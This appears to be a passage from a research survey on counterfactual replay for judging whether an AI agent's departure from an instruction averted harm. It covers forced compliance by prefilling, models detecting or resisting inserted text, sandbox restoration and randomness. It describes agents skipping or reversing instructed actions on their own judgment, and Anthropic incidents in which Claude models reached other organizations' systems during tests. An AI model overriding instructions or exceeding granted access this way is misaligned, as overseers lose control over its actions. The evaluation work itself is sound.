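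### When the agent undoes the forced action

If the rerun forces the agent to delete the volume, the agent may restore it in the next step. Its earlier reasoning about customer records is still in its context, and removing those sentences may not help. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove an idea from a model's reasoning before it stopped coming back. Remarks about self-preservation disappeared after one to four removals, but plans were harder to remove.

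Some evidence suggests that agents seldom undo things unprompted. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put computer-use agents, which work through a mouse and keyboard, into a wrong state partway through a task. The agents rarely returned to the earlier state when they simply continued, but did so more than ten times as often when the researchers explicitly made that the goal. These agents had not objected to the actions that caused the problem, so an agent that skipped a volume on purpose may be quicker to restore it.

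The researchers also tested whether a recovery was complete by replaying the remaining actions of the original run from the recovered state and checking that they still completed the task. This test is useful because a restored volume might appear in the list but no longer be attached to the server that needs it.

The agent's recovery seems to count, because if this agent would have restored the volume within minutes, obeying would have done customers little harm. Shah describes the effect of changing a step as a total effect, which includes everything the agent does afterwards. It would also be odd to keep the colleague's check in the compliance branch but leave out the agent's own repairs.

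On the other hand, restoring the volume goes against the instruction, so the compliance branch also contains a departure, and the replay compares departing early with departing late. The colleague would check the deletion whoever had made it, but the agent restores the volume for the same reason it skipped the deletion. A similar problem arises with the planner and the executor, who would each have refused. Counting the recovery also gives the least credit to the agents that are best at repairing damage.

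The second argument is stronger when the question is whether following the instruction would have caused harm, but it does not apply to every recovery. If the agent restores the volume after a customer complains, an obedient agent might have done the same, so that recovery belongs in the estimate. If the agent restores the volume at once, without learning anything new, it is acting on its original objection. A reasonable rule is to block the reversal until something happens that would give an obedient agent a reason for it. The investigator should also report the result with the agent free to act. In the example, the averted harm is 40 points when the agent is held to the deletion and 20 when it is free, so its repairs account for the 20-point difference.

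Blocking also has a drawback, because each blocked or replaced action leaves a trace in the history, making it look less and less like one the agent would have produced.

### Whether models recognize inserted text

Adding an action to an agent's history is a form of prefilling, which means writing text on the model's side of a conversation as if the model had produced it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect prefilled text.

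They used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way across seven phrasings. Then they inserted text in the model's reasoning, as roughly the first 25 words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. The inserted text contained arguments either for or against the model's usual preference.

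The researchers measured detection and resistance. Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its text came from elsewhere. Resistance means its final answer moves away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it flags any text as foreign.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were. It never flagged text that it had really written, so its false positive rate was 0%. It resisted 48.6% of the opposing insertions into its reasoning. Detection and resistance often came apart:

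| Where the researchers inserted opposing text | Flagged it but went along with it | Resisted without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The detection rates are underestimates because models had to answer the standard question immediately. With the most effective prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

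Whether Claude Opus 4.5 flagged inserted text depended mainly on the text's style. The odds of flagging were almost five times as high when another model had rephrased the text, but resistance changed little. Resistance depended mainly on content, and its odds were about 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference. This is a problem for forced compliance, because the inserted action is always one the agent chose not to take.

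Higher stakes widened the gap between resisting inserted reasoning and detecting it. On 331 questions about ethics and AI conduct, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 87%, while its detection accuracy fell to near chance. In its replies, the model treated the inserted text as its own mistake or objected to the question, and almost never disowned the text. An agent might therefore undo a forced deletion without denying that it had made the deletion.

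Results for agents were less consistent. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing seriously harmful things, such as sabotaging research, and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered no in 88% of cases. The study included no real transcripts of the model's own misconduct for comparison, so the false positive rate is unknown.

On ordinary work, how well models recognized their own transcripts depended on the dataset. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on its own transcripts and on other models', so guessing would score 50%. With the basic wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on software repair tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% and 74%. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded.

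Some inserted messages were recognizable by their formatting. The evaluation software added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer did not show these tags, but Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats, and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on software tasks.

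When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models just to continue a conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. But a model can react to foreign text without mentioning it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next word. Chat-trained models were three to four times less uncertain when reading their own text than when reading other text. Inserting an opening on a topic the model had not been about to choose raised its uncertainty. Reporting an insertion relied on a different internal mechanism from this reaction, so a model's denial does not show that the insertion had no effect. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose contexts mix their own text with files and tool results.

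### How disowning the action biases averted harm

If an agent disowns or resists the forced deletion, the replay will probably underestimate the averted harm. The agent restores the volume or alerts staff more often than it would if it had chosen to delete the volume, which reduces the harm in the compliance branch. Suppose an agent that chose the deletion would restore the volume in 10% of runs. Harm would follow in 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56% of runs, and the averted harm would be 36 points. If forcing the deletion raises the restoration rate to 50%, the replay gives an averted harm of only 20 points.

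The label on the inserted action affects the size of this bias. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim, word for word, either as part of their own reasoning or as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was labeled as coming from an outside source, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The agent is therefore more likely to challenge the deletion if the log attributes it to an operator than if the log shows it as the agent's own tool call.

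The bias can also go the other way, adding harm to the compliance branch that the instruction did not cause. An agent that finds an action it does not recognize may stop work, leaving the other volumes in place while the disk fills. It may also reason for longer and run out of budget. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that inserting random text often made a model's later reasoning more than 50% longer, even when its final answer was still right. Where nobody can reverse the deletion, these effects may outweigh the first one, because the agent cannot repair the loss.

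Discarding the runs in which the agent disowns the deletion would be a bad way to fix this. Some models disown failures more readily than successes, so this could remove mostly the runs that went badly and lower the estimate of averted harm again.

### Checks on the forcing method

The best precaution is to use the agent's own compliant runs. If there are too few, the investigator should copy the format and style of the agent's earlier tool calls. When Wang and colleagues wrote their insertions using five of the model's own answers as examples, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three kinds of insertion fell from 34% to 6%, 35% to 0% and 9% to 0%. Resistance fell by less, so matching the style does not remove the bias.

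Canale and Soulis discard free-text fields, such as the stated reason for a refund, so that a replacement action cannot pass a message to the agent. The same rule suits a forced deletion. The transcript viewer may not show hidden tags, so the investigator has to inspect the raw request sent to the model.

The departure branch needs a matching control because, if it repeats the agent's own decision to skip the volume, only the compliance branch contains text the agent didn't write. The investigator can add a third set of runs in which someone else writes the decision to skip, in the same style as the forced deletion. If these runs end differently from those with the agent's own words, inserting text is itself affecting the outcome.

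At the end of each run, the investigator can ask a copy of the agent whether it wrote all of its earlier messages, and ask the same about untouched runs to measure false positives. It is better not to warn the agent beforehand, because in experiments by Wang and colleagues, a warning raised Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to opposing insertions by 17 to 45 percentage points and also made the model abandon some positions that were its own. Since an agent can resist without detecting anything, the investigator should also count how often it reverses the forced action, and compare this with how often it reverses the action in runs where it complied unprompted.

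Finally, it helps to force compliance in more than one way, because a single replaced action, a confirming message from the user and the agent's own compliant runs have different weaknesses. If all three give an averted harm of around 40 points, the choice of method probably matters little. If they give 20, 40 and 50, the investigator should report that range and look at what the agent did after the deletion in each case.

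## Restoring the episode and comparing the two branches

Forcing the agent to comply is one step of a longer procedure. To estimate the averted harm for a single departure, an investigator works through these steps:

1. Find the departure point, the last state of the episode before the agent departed from the instruction.
2. Restore that state in a sandbox, including files, databases, running programs, the clock, permissions, the agent's context and its remaining budget.
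3. Check that the restored state matches the original one.
4. Make the agent carry out the compliant action.
5. Let the episode continue to a horizon chosen beforehand.
6. Apply the outcome check and record the harm.
7. Go back to the snapshot and repeat steps 4 to 6 until there are enough continuations to average.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with the agent's original departure in place of the compliant action, using the same number of continuations.
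9. Subtract the average harm in the departure branch from the average harm in the compliance branch.

### Finding the departure point

If an agent deletes something it should have kept, the log shows when. An omission is harder to date, because no tool call corresponds to skipping a volume. The investigator can date it to the step where the agent moved on to the next volume. But if the instruction didn't specify an order, the agent could still have returned to the skipped volume, and its departure became final only when it reported the task as done. In the storage example, the investigator can date the omission from the agent's text, because the agent gave its reason when it skipped the volume.

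Restoring an episode to a point that is off by one step can change the result. Canale and Soulis restored the run with the incomplete late-delivery email to the moment before that email and replayed the email unchanged. The agent then completed the task in one of five continuations. When they restored the run one step earlier and replayed the preceding refund, the agent succeeded in three of five, presumably because it wrote a new email. Likewise, if an investigator restores an episode to a point too long before a departure, the agent may no longer depart from its instructions.

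### What to restore

An agent's actions change several things at once, and restoring a snapshot that leaves one of them out creates a situation that never existed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database, and rewinding the agent's conversation does not undo them either. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes the same problem with running programs, whose state no longer matches the files if a rollback covers only the files.

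Saving the files is enough under narrower conditions. *TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds a sandbox this way only if each action runs as a fresh process that ends before the next action starts, nothing depends on background programs or open connections, and all lasting changes are in designated directories. Otherwise it keeps the sandbox running. An agent that manages servers will often fail these conditions because a database, for example, is a background program.

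The clock matters because many safeguards expire. If the sandbox shows the date of the investigation, a backup with a two-week retention period may already be gone, and deleting the volume will look more harmful than it would have been during the episode. Repairs also take steps, so the replay needs the agent's original step budget. An agent that had four steps left when it skipped deleting the volume might have been unable to restore it after a deletion, and a fresh allowance of 50 steps would make compliance look too safe.

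Software built to resume work can be unsuitable for reconstructing the past. When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a new branch from a checkpoint, it removes any permissions that have since expired or been revoked. This is sensible for security, but if the company responded to the incident by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete volumes, the forced deletion would fail in the replay and compliance would appear harmless. Guo and colleagues' software adds a description of earlier attempts to the agent's context to help it avoid repeating mistakes. The investigator has to switch this off for a counterfactual replay, because the original agent did not know how either branch would end. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, the agent sees only its own history up to the snapshot.

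Often nobody will have saved a snapshot, because nobody knew a departure was coming. The investigator can then start from an earlier known state and re-execute the recorded actions, as Canale and Soulis do. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the whole system and feed it the recorded replies of its models and tools, stopping at the first request that differs from the recording. This rebuilds the agent's side of the episode, but the investigator still has to restore the outside systems separately.

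### Checking the restoration

A simple check is to confirm that the restored copy has the same hash, a short fingerprint of the saved data, as the snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this check can miss a serious error. They ran a fixed script, with no language model involved, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each of 24 states, with identical hashes and the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

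The software drew its random failures from a stream of numbers, and the snapshot had not recorded the position in that stream. The differences disappeared once the researchers saved and restored the position. The hash check detected all 45 changes they deliberately made to single fields, but a hash cannot reveal something the snapshot omits. Comparing final outcomes would also have missed the problem, because the script retried failed calls and reached the same result every time.

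To judge a departure, the investigator therefore has to compare the replies the agent received with the original log, step by step. Starting both branches from one restored copy also helps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this makes the comparison between the branches valid, but that only a comparison with the original run shows whether they started from the right state.

A replay can diverge from the original run even when its starting point has been verified. Luan and colleagues replayed 536 failures of multi-agent systems, rebuilding every step before the failure exactly and setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Only 81% of the replays reproduced the recorded failure, though that was higher than the 68% they got by rerunning the whole task. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because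 it had received too many. Some of the shortfall was measurement error, because the language model that compared the failures sometimes missed a match.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this kind of variation for coding agents. Li and colleagues run the correct solution to each task three times and drop the task if the test results differ, which removed 7% to 9% of candidates. They also freeze the versions of all software packages and answer web requests from a recording. A recording is less useful for studying a departure, because it contains replies only to requests made during the original run. An agent that has just deleted the volume may ask for a list of recoverable volumes, which the original agent never needed. Li and colleagues exclude tasks with requests that have no recorded reply, but an investigator who did so would lose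 the continuations in which compliance led the agent to make new requests. The sandbox therefore needs a working copy of the storage service.

### Why the departure needs replays of its own

Replaying the departure is useful because the log contains only one of the many outcomes that could have followed it. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times from the beginning with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

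Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test in which an internal research model recognized that the system it was attacking belonged to a real company, and stopped. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions, with another model simulating the tools' replies. The research model stopped in only 5.5% of these runs. The original transcript alone would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

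Using the recorded outcome also tends to overstate the harm averted, because investigators usually look at departures where the recorded harm is zero. In the storage example, comparing the compliance branch with the log gives 60 − 0 = 60 points of averted harm, when the correct figure is 60 − 20 = 40. The error is worse when following the instruction makes no difference to the harm. If harm follows in 20% of runs either way, the departure averted nothing, but comparing with the log gives 20 points.

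*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), a study of agents in simulated households, avoids this problem by executing the original action again and running 16 continuations from it, the same number as for each alternative. Li and colleagues compare a single new continuation with the recorded outcome, but they do so to train a model on 24,000 runs, over which much of the chance variation averages out. They warn that a single pair of continuations does not establish what one action contributed.

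Replaying both branches also removes some side effects of the restart from the comparison. If restored agents are a little more careful than uninterrupted ones, by the same amount in both branches, the subtraction cancels the difference. It does not cancel an effect that matters in only one branch. For example, if the restart breaks the agent's connection to the storage service, the agent will take longer to recover a deleted volume, which raises the harm in the compliance branch alone.

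### The design of ReplayRCA

The benchmark by Canale and Soulis, published in October 2026, is the best available model for the whole procedure. Its simulated retailer is deterministic, meaning that each tool's reply depends only on the current state and the request, so the agent is the only source of randomness. The software rebuilds a state by re-executing every recorded action, and it makes changes only after every observation matches the original byte for byte.

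After the changed action, the agent continues until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps. A program then compares refunds, cancellations, stock movements and required emails with the correct ones, checking amounts of money to the cent. Canale and Soulis tested this program on 720 generated tasks, and it always passed a solver given the answers and failed one that did nothing. An investigator can test an outcome check for harm in a similar way, by applying it to states in which the records are known to be lost or safe.

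Canale and Soulis call the five continuations of the agent's own action a paired placebo, after the inert treatment in a drug trial. To see how much the placebo matters, they picked steps at random in the 62 failed runs and replayed the agent's own action with no correction. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without the placebo, a useless correction could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

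The placebo can also reveal a harmful correction. In the late-delivery run, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed raising one refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed in all five continuations after this change, but succeeded in three of five after its own refund. The recorded run had also failed, so comparing the changed continuations with the log would have made the change look harmless.

The benchmark measures how well a correction repairs a failure, so its parts need translating before anyone can use them for departures:

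| Part of the design | Canale and Soulis | Replay of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Usually failed | Usually ended without harm |
| Changed action | A correction that another model proposes | The action that the instruction required |
| Placebo | The agent's own action | The agent's own departure |
| Outcome check | Whether the task is complete and correct | Whether harm occurred, and how much |
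| Positive result | The agent's action was worse than the correction | The agent's departure was better than compliance |

Canale and Soulis screened their runs for consistent outcomes, and a study of departures should not copy that step. They began with 143 candidate runs, 78 failures and 65 successes, and replayed the agent's own action five times in each. They kept only the failures in which the agent succeeded in at most one replay and the successes in which it succeeded in at least four, which left 62 failures and 41 successes. Screening makes the scores easier to interpret, but for departures it would remove the cases in which the outcome depended on luck, and a company that wants to know how often its agents prevent harm has to count those too. Because 24 of the 65 recorded successes did not meet the standard, a single recorded success is also weak evidence that an action works reliably.

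The benchmark covers one simulated business and agents based on small models. Canale and Soulis expect the method to work with real databases and virtual machines but have not shown that it does. Five continuations per branch may also be too few to judge a single departure.

### How long to let events run

The sandbox has to keep running after the agent has stopped, because harm from a deletion usually comes later. During that time, simulated customers ask for their records, scheduled jobs start and the disk fills up. A benchmark can stop when the agent finishes because a program can score the result at once.

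A short horizon can make a departure look better or worse than it was, depending on which branch does its damage first. Here are some invented figures for the storage example, in which the seven-day row matches the rates used so far:

| Horizon | Harm in the compliance branch | Harm in the departure branch | Average harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| 3 days | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
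| 7 days | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 14 days | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

If the replay stops after one day, the agent gets too little credit because few customers have needed the missing records yet. If it stops after three days, the agent gets too much credit because most of the harm from deletion has appeared but the disk is not yet full.

To choose a horizon, the investigator can list the ways each branch might cause harm, estimate how long each harm would take to appear, and set the horizon beyond the longest estimate. A reasonable upper limit is the point where staff would have reviewed the system anyway, since what happens afterwards depends mostly on them. Both branches should cover the same length of simulated time, even if the agent takes more steps in one.

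The Anthropic experiment shows how much can depend on this choice. The model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. If each further ten actions had the same independent chance of a stop, the model would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs. If its decisions were so strongly correlated that a run that did not stop in the first ten actions never would, the figure would stay at 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which figure is closer to the truth.

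A longer horizon also requires a better sandbox. Li and colleagues call a sandbox "forkable at horizon *h*" if any fixed sequence of *h* actions has the same possible results, with the same probabilities, from the restored state as from the original. A sandbox may meet this condition for ten actions but not for a thousand, because longer sequences involve more of the surrounding systems.

A different outcome check can sometimes replace a long wait. A program can test whether any recoverable copy of the records still exists, instead of running the sandbox until a customer asks for them. This is quicker and less noisy, but it measures exposure to harm rather than actual harm, since some lost records are ones nobody would have needed.

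### Keeping the sandbox isolated

The compliance branch deliberately carries out a potentially harmful action many times. If the sandbox has a working connection to the company's cloud account, the replay can delete the real volume.

Test environments are sometimes less isolated than their users believe. Anthropic's September 2026 account describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) locates the fault in a third party's evaluation environment. Anthropic found the models' behavior reckless but believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

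An investigator also cannot count on the agent to notice that it is on the real internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. Searching the logs afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents. The fourth came to light in August, in transcripts that the search had missed.

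Before forcing the action, the investigator should run a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach a public website and the company's live account, and go ahead only if both attempts fail. A faithful snapshot also contains real passwords and access keys. The investigator can replace these with substitutes in the same format that only the copied services accept.

For the same reason, one restoration method is unsuitable here. Guo and colleagues handle remote services that cannot take snapshots by letting the agent change the live service and recording how to reverse each change. This is useful for correcting ordinary mistakes, but in a counterfactual replay it would mean actually deleting the customer's records and then trying to restore them.

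## Randomness in the agent and its environment

In the storage example, harm follows in 60% of the runs where the agent deletes the volume. That 60% could come from chance events after the fork, the point where the two branches separate, or from a fact that was already true before the fork but that the investigator doesn't know. An investigator can sometimes look up the missing fact, but can only average over chance events.

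### Where the variation comes from

| Source of variation | Can the investigator fix it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of words by the agent's model | Yes, with a fixed seed, if the investigator controls the software that runs the model |
| Small numerical differences on the provider's servers | Only with special software, which is slower |
| Timing and failures of tools | Partly, by freezing software versions and scripting the failures |
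| Simulated users | Yes if they follow a script; if a language model plays them, they vary as the agent does |
| Other agents | As for simulated users, but they also react to what happens in each branch |
| Facts from before the fork, such as whether a backup exists | Yes, if the snapshot includes them |

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how quickly this makes two runs of a coding agent diverge. They collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software bugs. For one model at its normal temperature, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by about the fifth token.

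Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, only delayed the divergence, to about the 56th token for the same model. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

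Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that results vary mainly because the load on providers' shared servers varies, and with it the number of requests that a server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this number, the batch size, changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. LMSYS released software that gives the same result for any batch size. In one test, the ordinary version produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the new version produced one. The new version ran about 34% slower on average.

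Investigators should be wary of replaying an episode at temperature zero if the agent originally ran at a higher temperature, because the change can affect how well the agent works. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20% at zero. If an agent using that model had departed from its instructions at the normal temperature, an investigator replaying the episode at zero would be testing a less capable agent.

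Tools also add variation. Li and colleagues dropped coding tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. They found that most of the dropped tests in one collection depended on time zones or on details such as the order in which a program lists the members of a set. After this screening, some tests' results still varied with the order in which the file system listed files.

### A fact that the snapshot preserves

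Suppose the 60% in the storage example reflects only whether last night's backup ran. If it did, staff can always restore the records within the hour; otherwise, deletion always causes harm. The investigator knows from company records that the backup fails to run for 60% of volumes like this one.

The investigator can build the sandbox so that each continuation randomly has a backup or lacks one. About 60 of 100 compliance runs then end in harm, and the investigator learns nothing about this particular volume. Alternatively, the investigator can restore the backup system as it was on the day of the episode. Then either every compliance run starts with the same backup or none has one, and harm follows in either 0% or 100% of them.

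Restoring the backup's real state makes the verdict on the episode definite. The chance that compliance would have caused harm becomes either 0% or 100%, whereas the overall rates only narrow it to between 50% and 75%. The disk still fills up in 20% of runs of the departure branch, but this doesn't affect the verdict, because the real episode is known to have ended well.

A simple way to look for facts like this is to run several compliance continuations from one faithful snapshot. If some end in harm and others don't, chance events after the fork still affect the outcome. If they all end the same way, a fact in the snapshot may have decided the outcome, but the continuations may also have repeated the same chance events. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, describe this problem at Amazon's cloud service, where starting many copies of one snapshot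 also copies the state of any random number generator inside it. Refreshing the operating system's supply of random numbers is not enough, because many programs keep a separate generator that continues from its saved state.

In a replay, 100 supposedly independent continuations could therefore all contain the same tool failure at the same moment. To make the runs independent, an investigator has to reseed every generator after restoring the snapshot. Some systems reseed themselves, which is a problem if the investigator wants chance events to repeat. Brooker and colleagues note that Windows can detect that someone has restored or cloned a virtual machine, and that its cryptography software uses this signal to avoid repeating its output.

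### Fresh and shared randomness

With shared randomness, the investigator pairs each compliance run with a departure run that uses the same random numbers, so the same customers ask for records at the same times and the same colleague is on duty in both.

Suppose the investigator runs 100 such pairs. In 45 pairs only the compliance run ends in harm, in 5 only the departure run does, in 15 both do, and in 35 neither does. The overall rates of harm are still 60% for compliance and 20% for departure, but the investigator can now see which outcomes occur together. In the real episode, the agent departed from its instructions and no harm followed. The departure run also ended without harm in 80 of the pairs, and in 45 of those 80 the compliance run ended in harm. This gives a single figure of 56%, whereas fresh randomness gave a range.

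Sharing randomness can also make the average effect much easier to measure. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates a forest fire with eight firefighting agents. The software saves the state of the random number generator together with the fire, so an investigator can remove one agent's action and replay what follows with the same random numbers. Moghaddasi did this for 256 actions over a single step. In this simulation, fighting the fire can never increase burning in that step, but with fresh randomness it appeared to do so in 47% of the individual comparisons. With shared randomness it appeared to do so in none, and the variance of the comparisons was roughly 900 times smaller.

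The advantage of sharing draws may not last over a whole episode. When Moghaddasi replayed actions to the end of the fire, the results were too noisy to rank one agent's possible actions, even with 256 shared draws per action. Sharing may also help little with yes-or-no outcomes. In the storage example above, it lowers the variance of the difference between the branches by only 15%.

One difficulty is giving each event the same random number in both branches. If all chance events draw from one stream of numbers, and the compliance branch needs an extra number for a recovery attempt, every later event in that branch receives the number meant for the next event. Using separate streams for customers, staff and tools, with a number reserved for each hour or each request, prevents this. *CounterPlay* (2026), a study of simulated driving, similarly draws one number for each driver at each time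 step and uses it in every branch. Even so, a driver who sees different traffic in two branches has different probabilities of braking and swerving, so the same number can lead to different actions.

### Causal Agent Replay and the re-rolling of later steps

Shah, whose software can force an action and rerun an agent, treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of earlier variables and random noise. The agent's action depends on its context and the randomness of the language model. The tool's reply depends on the action, and a scoring rule gives the finished run a score between 0 and 1. An intervention replaces one of these variables and reruns everything after it.

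The same intervention can lead to different outcomes, so Shah's software reports how often the reruns end badly, with a confidence interval. Its most basic intervention has the agent decide again at one step and changes nothing else. If the outcomes shift, they must be sensitive to that step.

One problem is that repeating a step also repeats every later one. Rerunning from the step where the storage agent only lists the volumes gives it a new chance to delete the volume a few steps later, so the listing seems to affect the records although it did nothing to them. To correct for this, Shah blames the last step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. After that point, choosing again no longer changes how the run ends.

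A replay of a departure avoids part of this problem, because the investigator already knows which step to study and replays both branches. Later steps are re-rolled in both, so re-rolling does not bias the difference between the branches' averages. However, it leaves no natural way to pair a compliance run with a particular departure run. Shah writes that isolating a step's direct effect would require shared randomness across branches, which is hard once the agents' contexts differ, and leaves the problem for later work.

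Shah also uses the Shapley value to deal with steps that matter only in combination. This rule from game theory averages what each step adds over all possible combinations. The same rule could divide credit between two agents that each refuse to delete a volume. Each agent gets half of the credit whether one refusal would have been enough to save the records or both were necessary, and the total is never more than the one loss averted.

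The evidence for these methods comes from small artificial models in which Shah set the correct answer in advance. In one, the run fails only if two of three steps both go wrong. The software assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and almost nothing to the third, and the total of 0.909 was close to the correct 0.91. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether the software finds the right step in a real agent's run, where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

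### Inferring the noise behind a real episode

Shared randomness is straightforward when a simulator generates both branches. The real episode is harder, because nobody recorded most of its chance events. Several research groups have tried to reconstruct them in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden noise, by finding values that would have produced what actually happened.
2. Change the action or the instruction.
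3. Run the model forward again with the same noise.

The most common way to model the randomness in a language model's choice of tokens is Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible next token, the software takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It then picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with the probability the model gave it. To find out what the model would have done in another situation, the investigator keeps the same random numbers but uses the probabilities the model produces in that situation.

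Here is an invented example for the agent's next action after the departure point, treating each action as one token:

| Next action | Noise in both branches | Probability and total after skipping | Probability and total after deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to the next volume | 0.2 | 50%, −0.49 | 60%, −0.31 |
| Write to the owner | 1.1 | 30%, −0.10 | 20%, −0.51 |
| Check the disk | 0.4 | 20%, −1.21 | 20%, −1.21 |

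If the agent skips the volume, it then writes to the owner, because that option has the highest total. If it deletes the volume instead, the same noise makes it go on to the next one. When the noise wasn't stored, the investigator can draw many sets of random numbers, keep those that reproduce the observed choice, and check which choice each set produces in the other branch.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed the Gumbel-max method because it has a property called counterfactual stability. This means that the result changes from the observed option to another only if the intervention made the other option more likely relative to the observed one. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text.

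In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extended the method to an agent and its environment together. Their agent is a language model that configures a mobile phone network. An operator gives an instruction, the model sets up the network, the network returns measurements, and the model writes a report. They wanted to know what the report would have contained if the operator had worded the instruction differently.

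The software stores the model's token noise while it runs. The noise in the network environment is unknown, so a neural network estimates it from the settings and the measurements. The model then receives the new instruction with its stored token noise. A simulator runs the new settings with the estimated environment noise, and the model writes a new report.

In 100 tests, another language model compared the candidate reports with the correct one. It picked the report from this method 92 times and one from an independent run of the "real" network, itself a detailed emulator, the other eight times. So for a question about one particular episode, a simplified simulator with the right noise did better than a realistic system with fresh noise.

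The result depends on favorable conditions. The simulator and the emulator used the same underlying software and layout, and each episode had only one round of action and response. The correct report came from rerunning the emulator with the same random seed, so the test also assumes that the seed defines what would have happened. Judging a departure in the middle of a long episode would require inferring the noise over many rounds, which Farzaneh and colleagues leave for future work.

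*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) objects that token-level methods tie the noise to tokens rather than to the meaning of an action. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is whether the agent would also have been cautious with a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Because the inferred noise favored the token "2", token-level methods raise that token's probability in the lion scene, and so they predict that a cautious agent would have been reckless.

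The same thing could happen with storage volumes. Suppose the agent skips one volume and then picks number 4 on the list to delete next. In the compliance branch the list is one entry shorter, so number 4 is a different volume. Reusing the token noise makes the agent more likely to pick number 4 again and delete that volume, for reasons unrelated to the instruction.

Pona and colleagues instead describe each action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "not cautious". They infer the noise behind that description, work out the description that fits the new situation, and choose among actions that match it. In one experiment, they altered a model so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with theirs.

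This is a fair test of consistency, but the method is designed to preserve the feature that the test measures, so the test doesn't show that the altered model would have kept the profession. The investigator also has to choose the descriptions, and when judging a departure from instructions, that choice could decide the result. An investigator who describes the storage agent as "protective of data" will predict that it restores the volume after a forced deletion, while one who writes "follows the user's priorities" may predict the opposite. The experiments used small models, and the method needs many samples from each.

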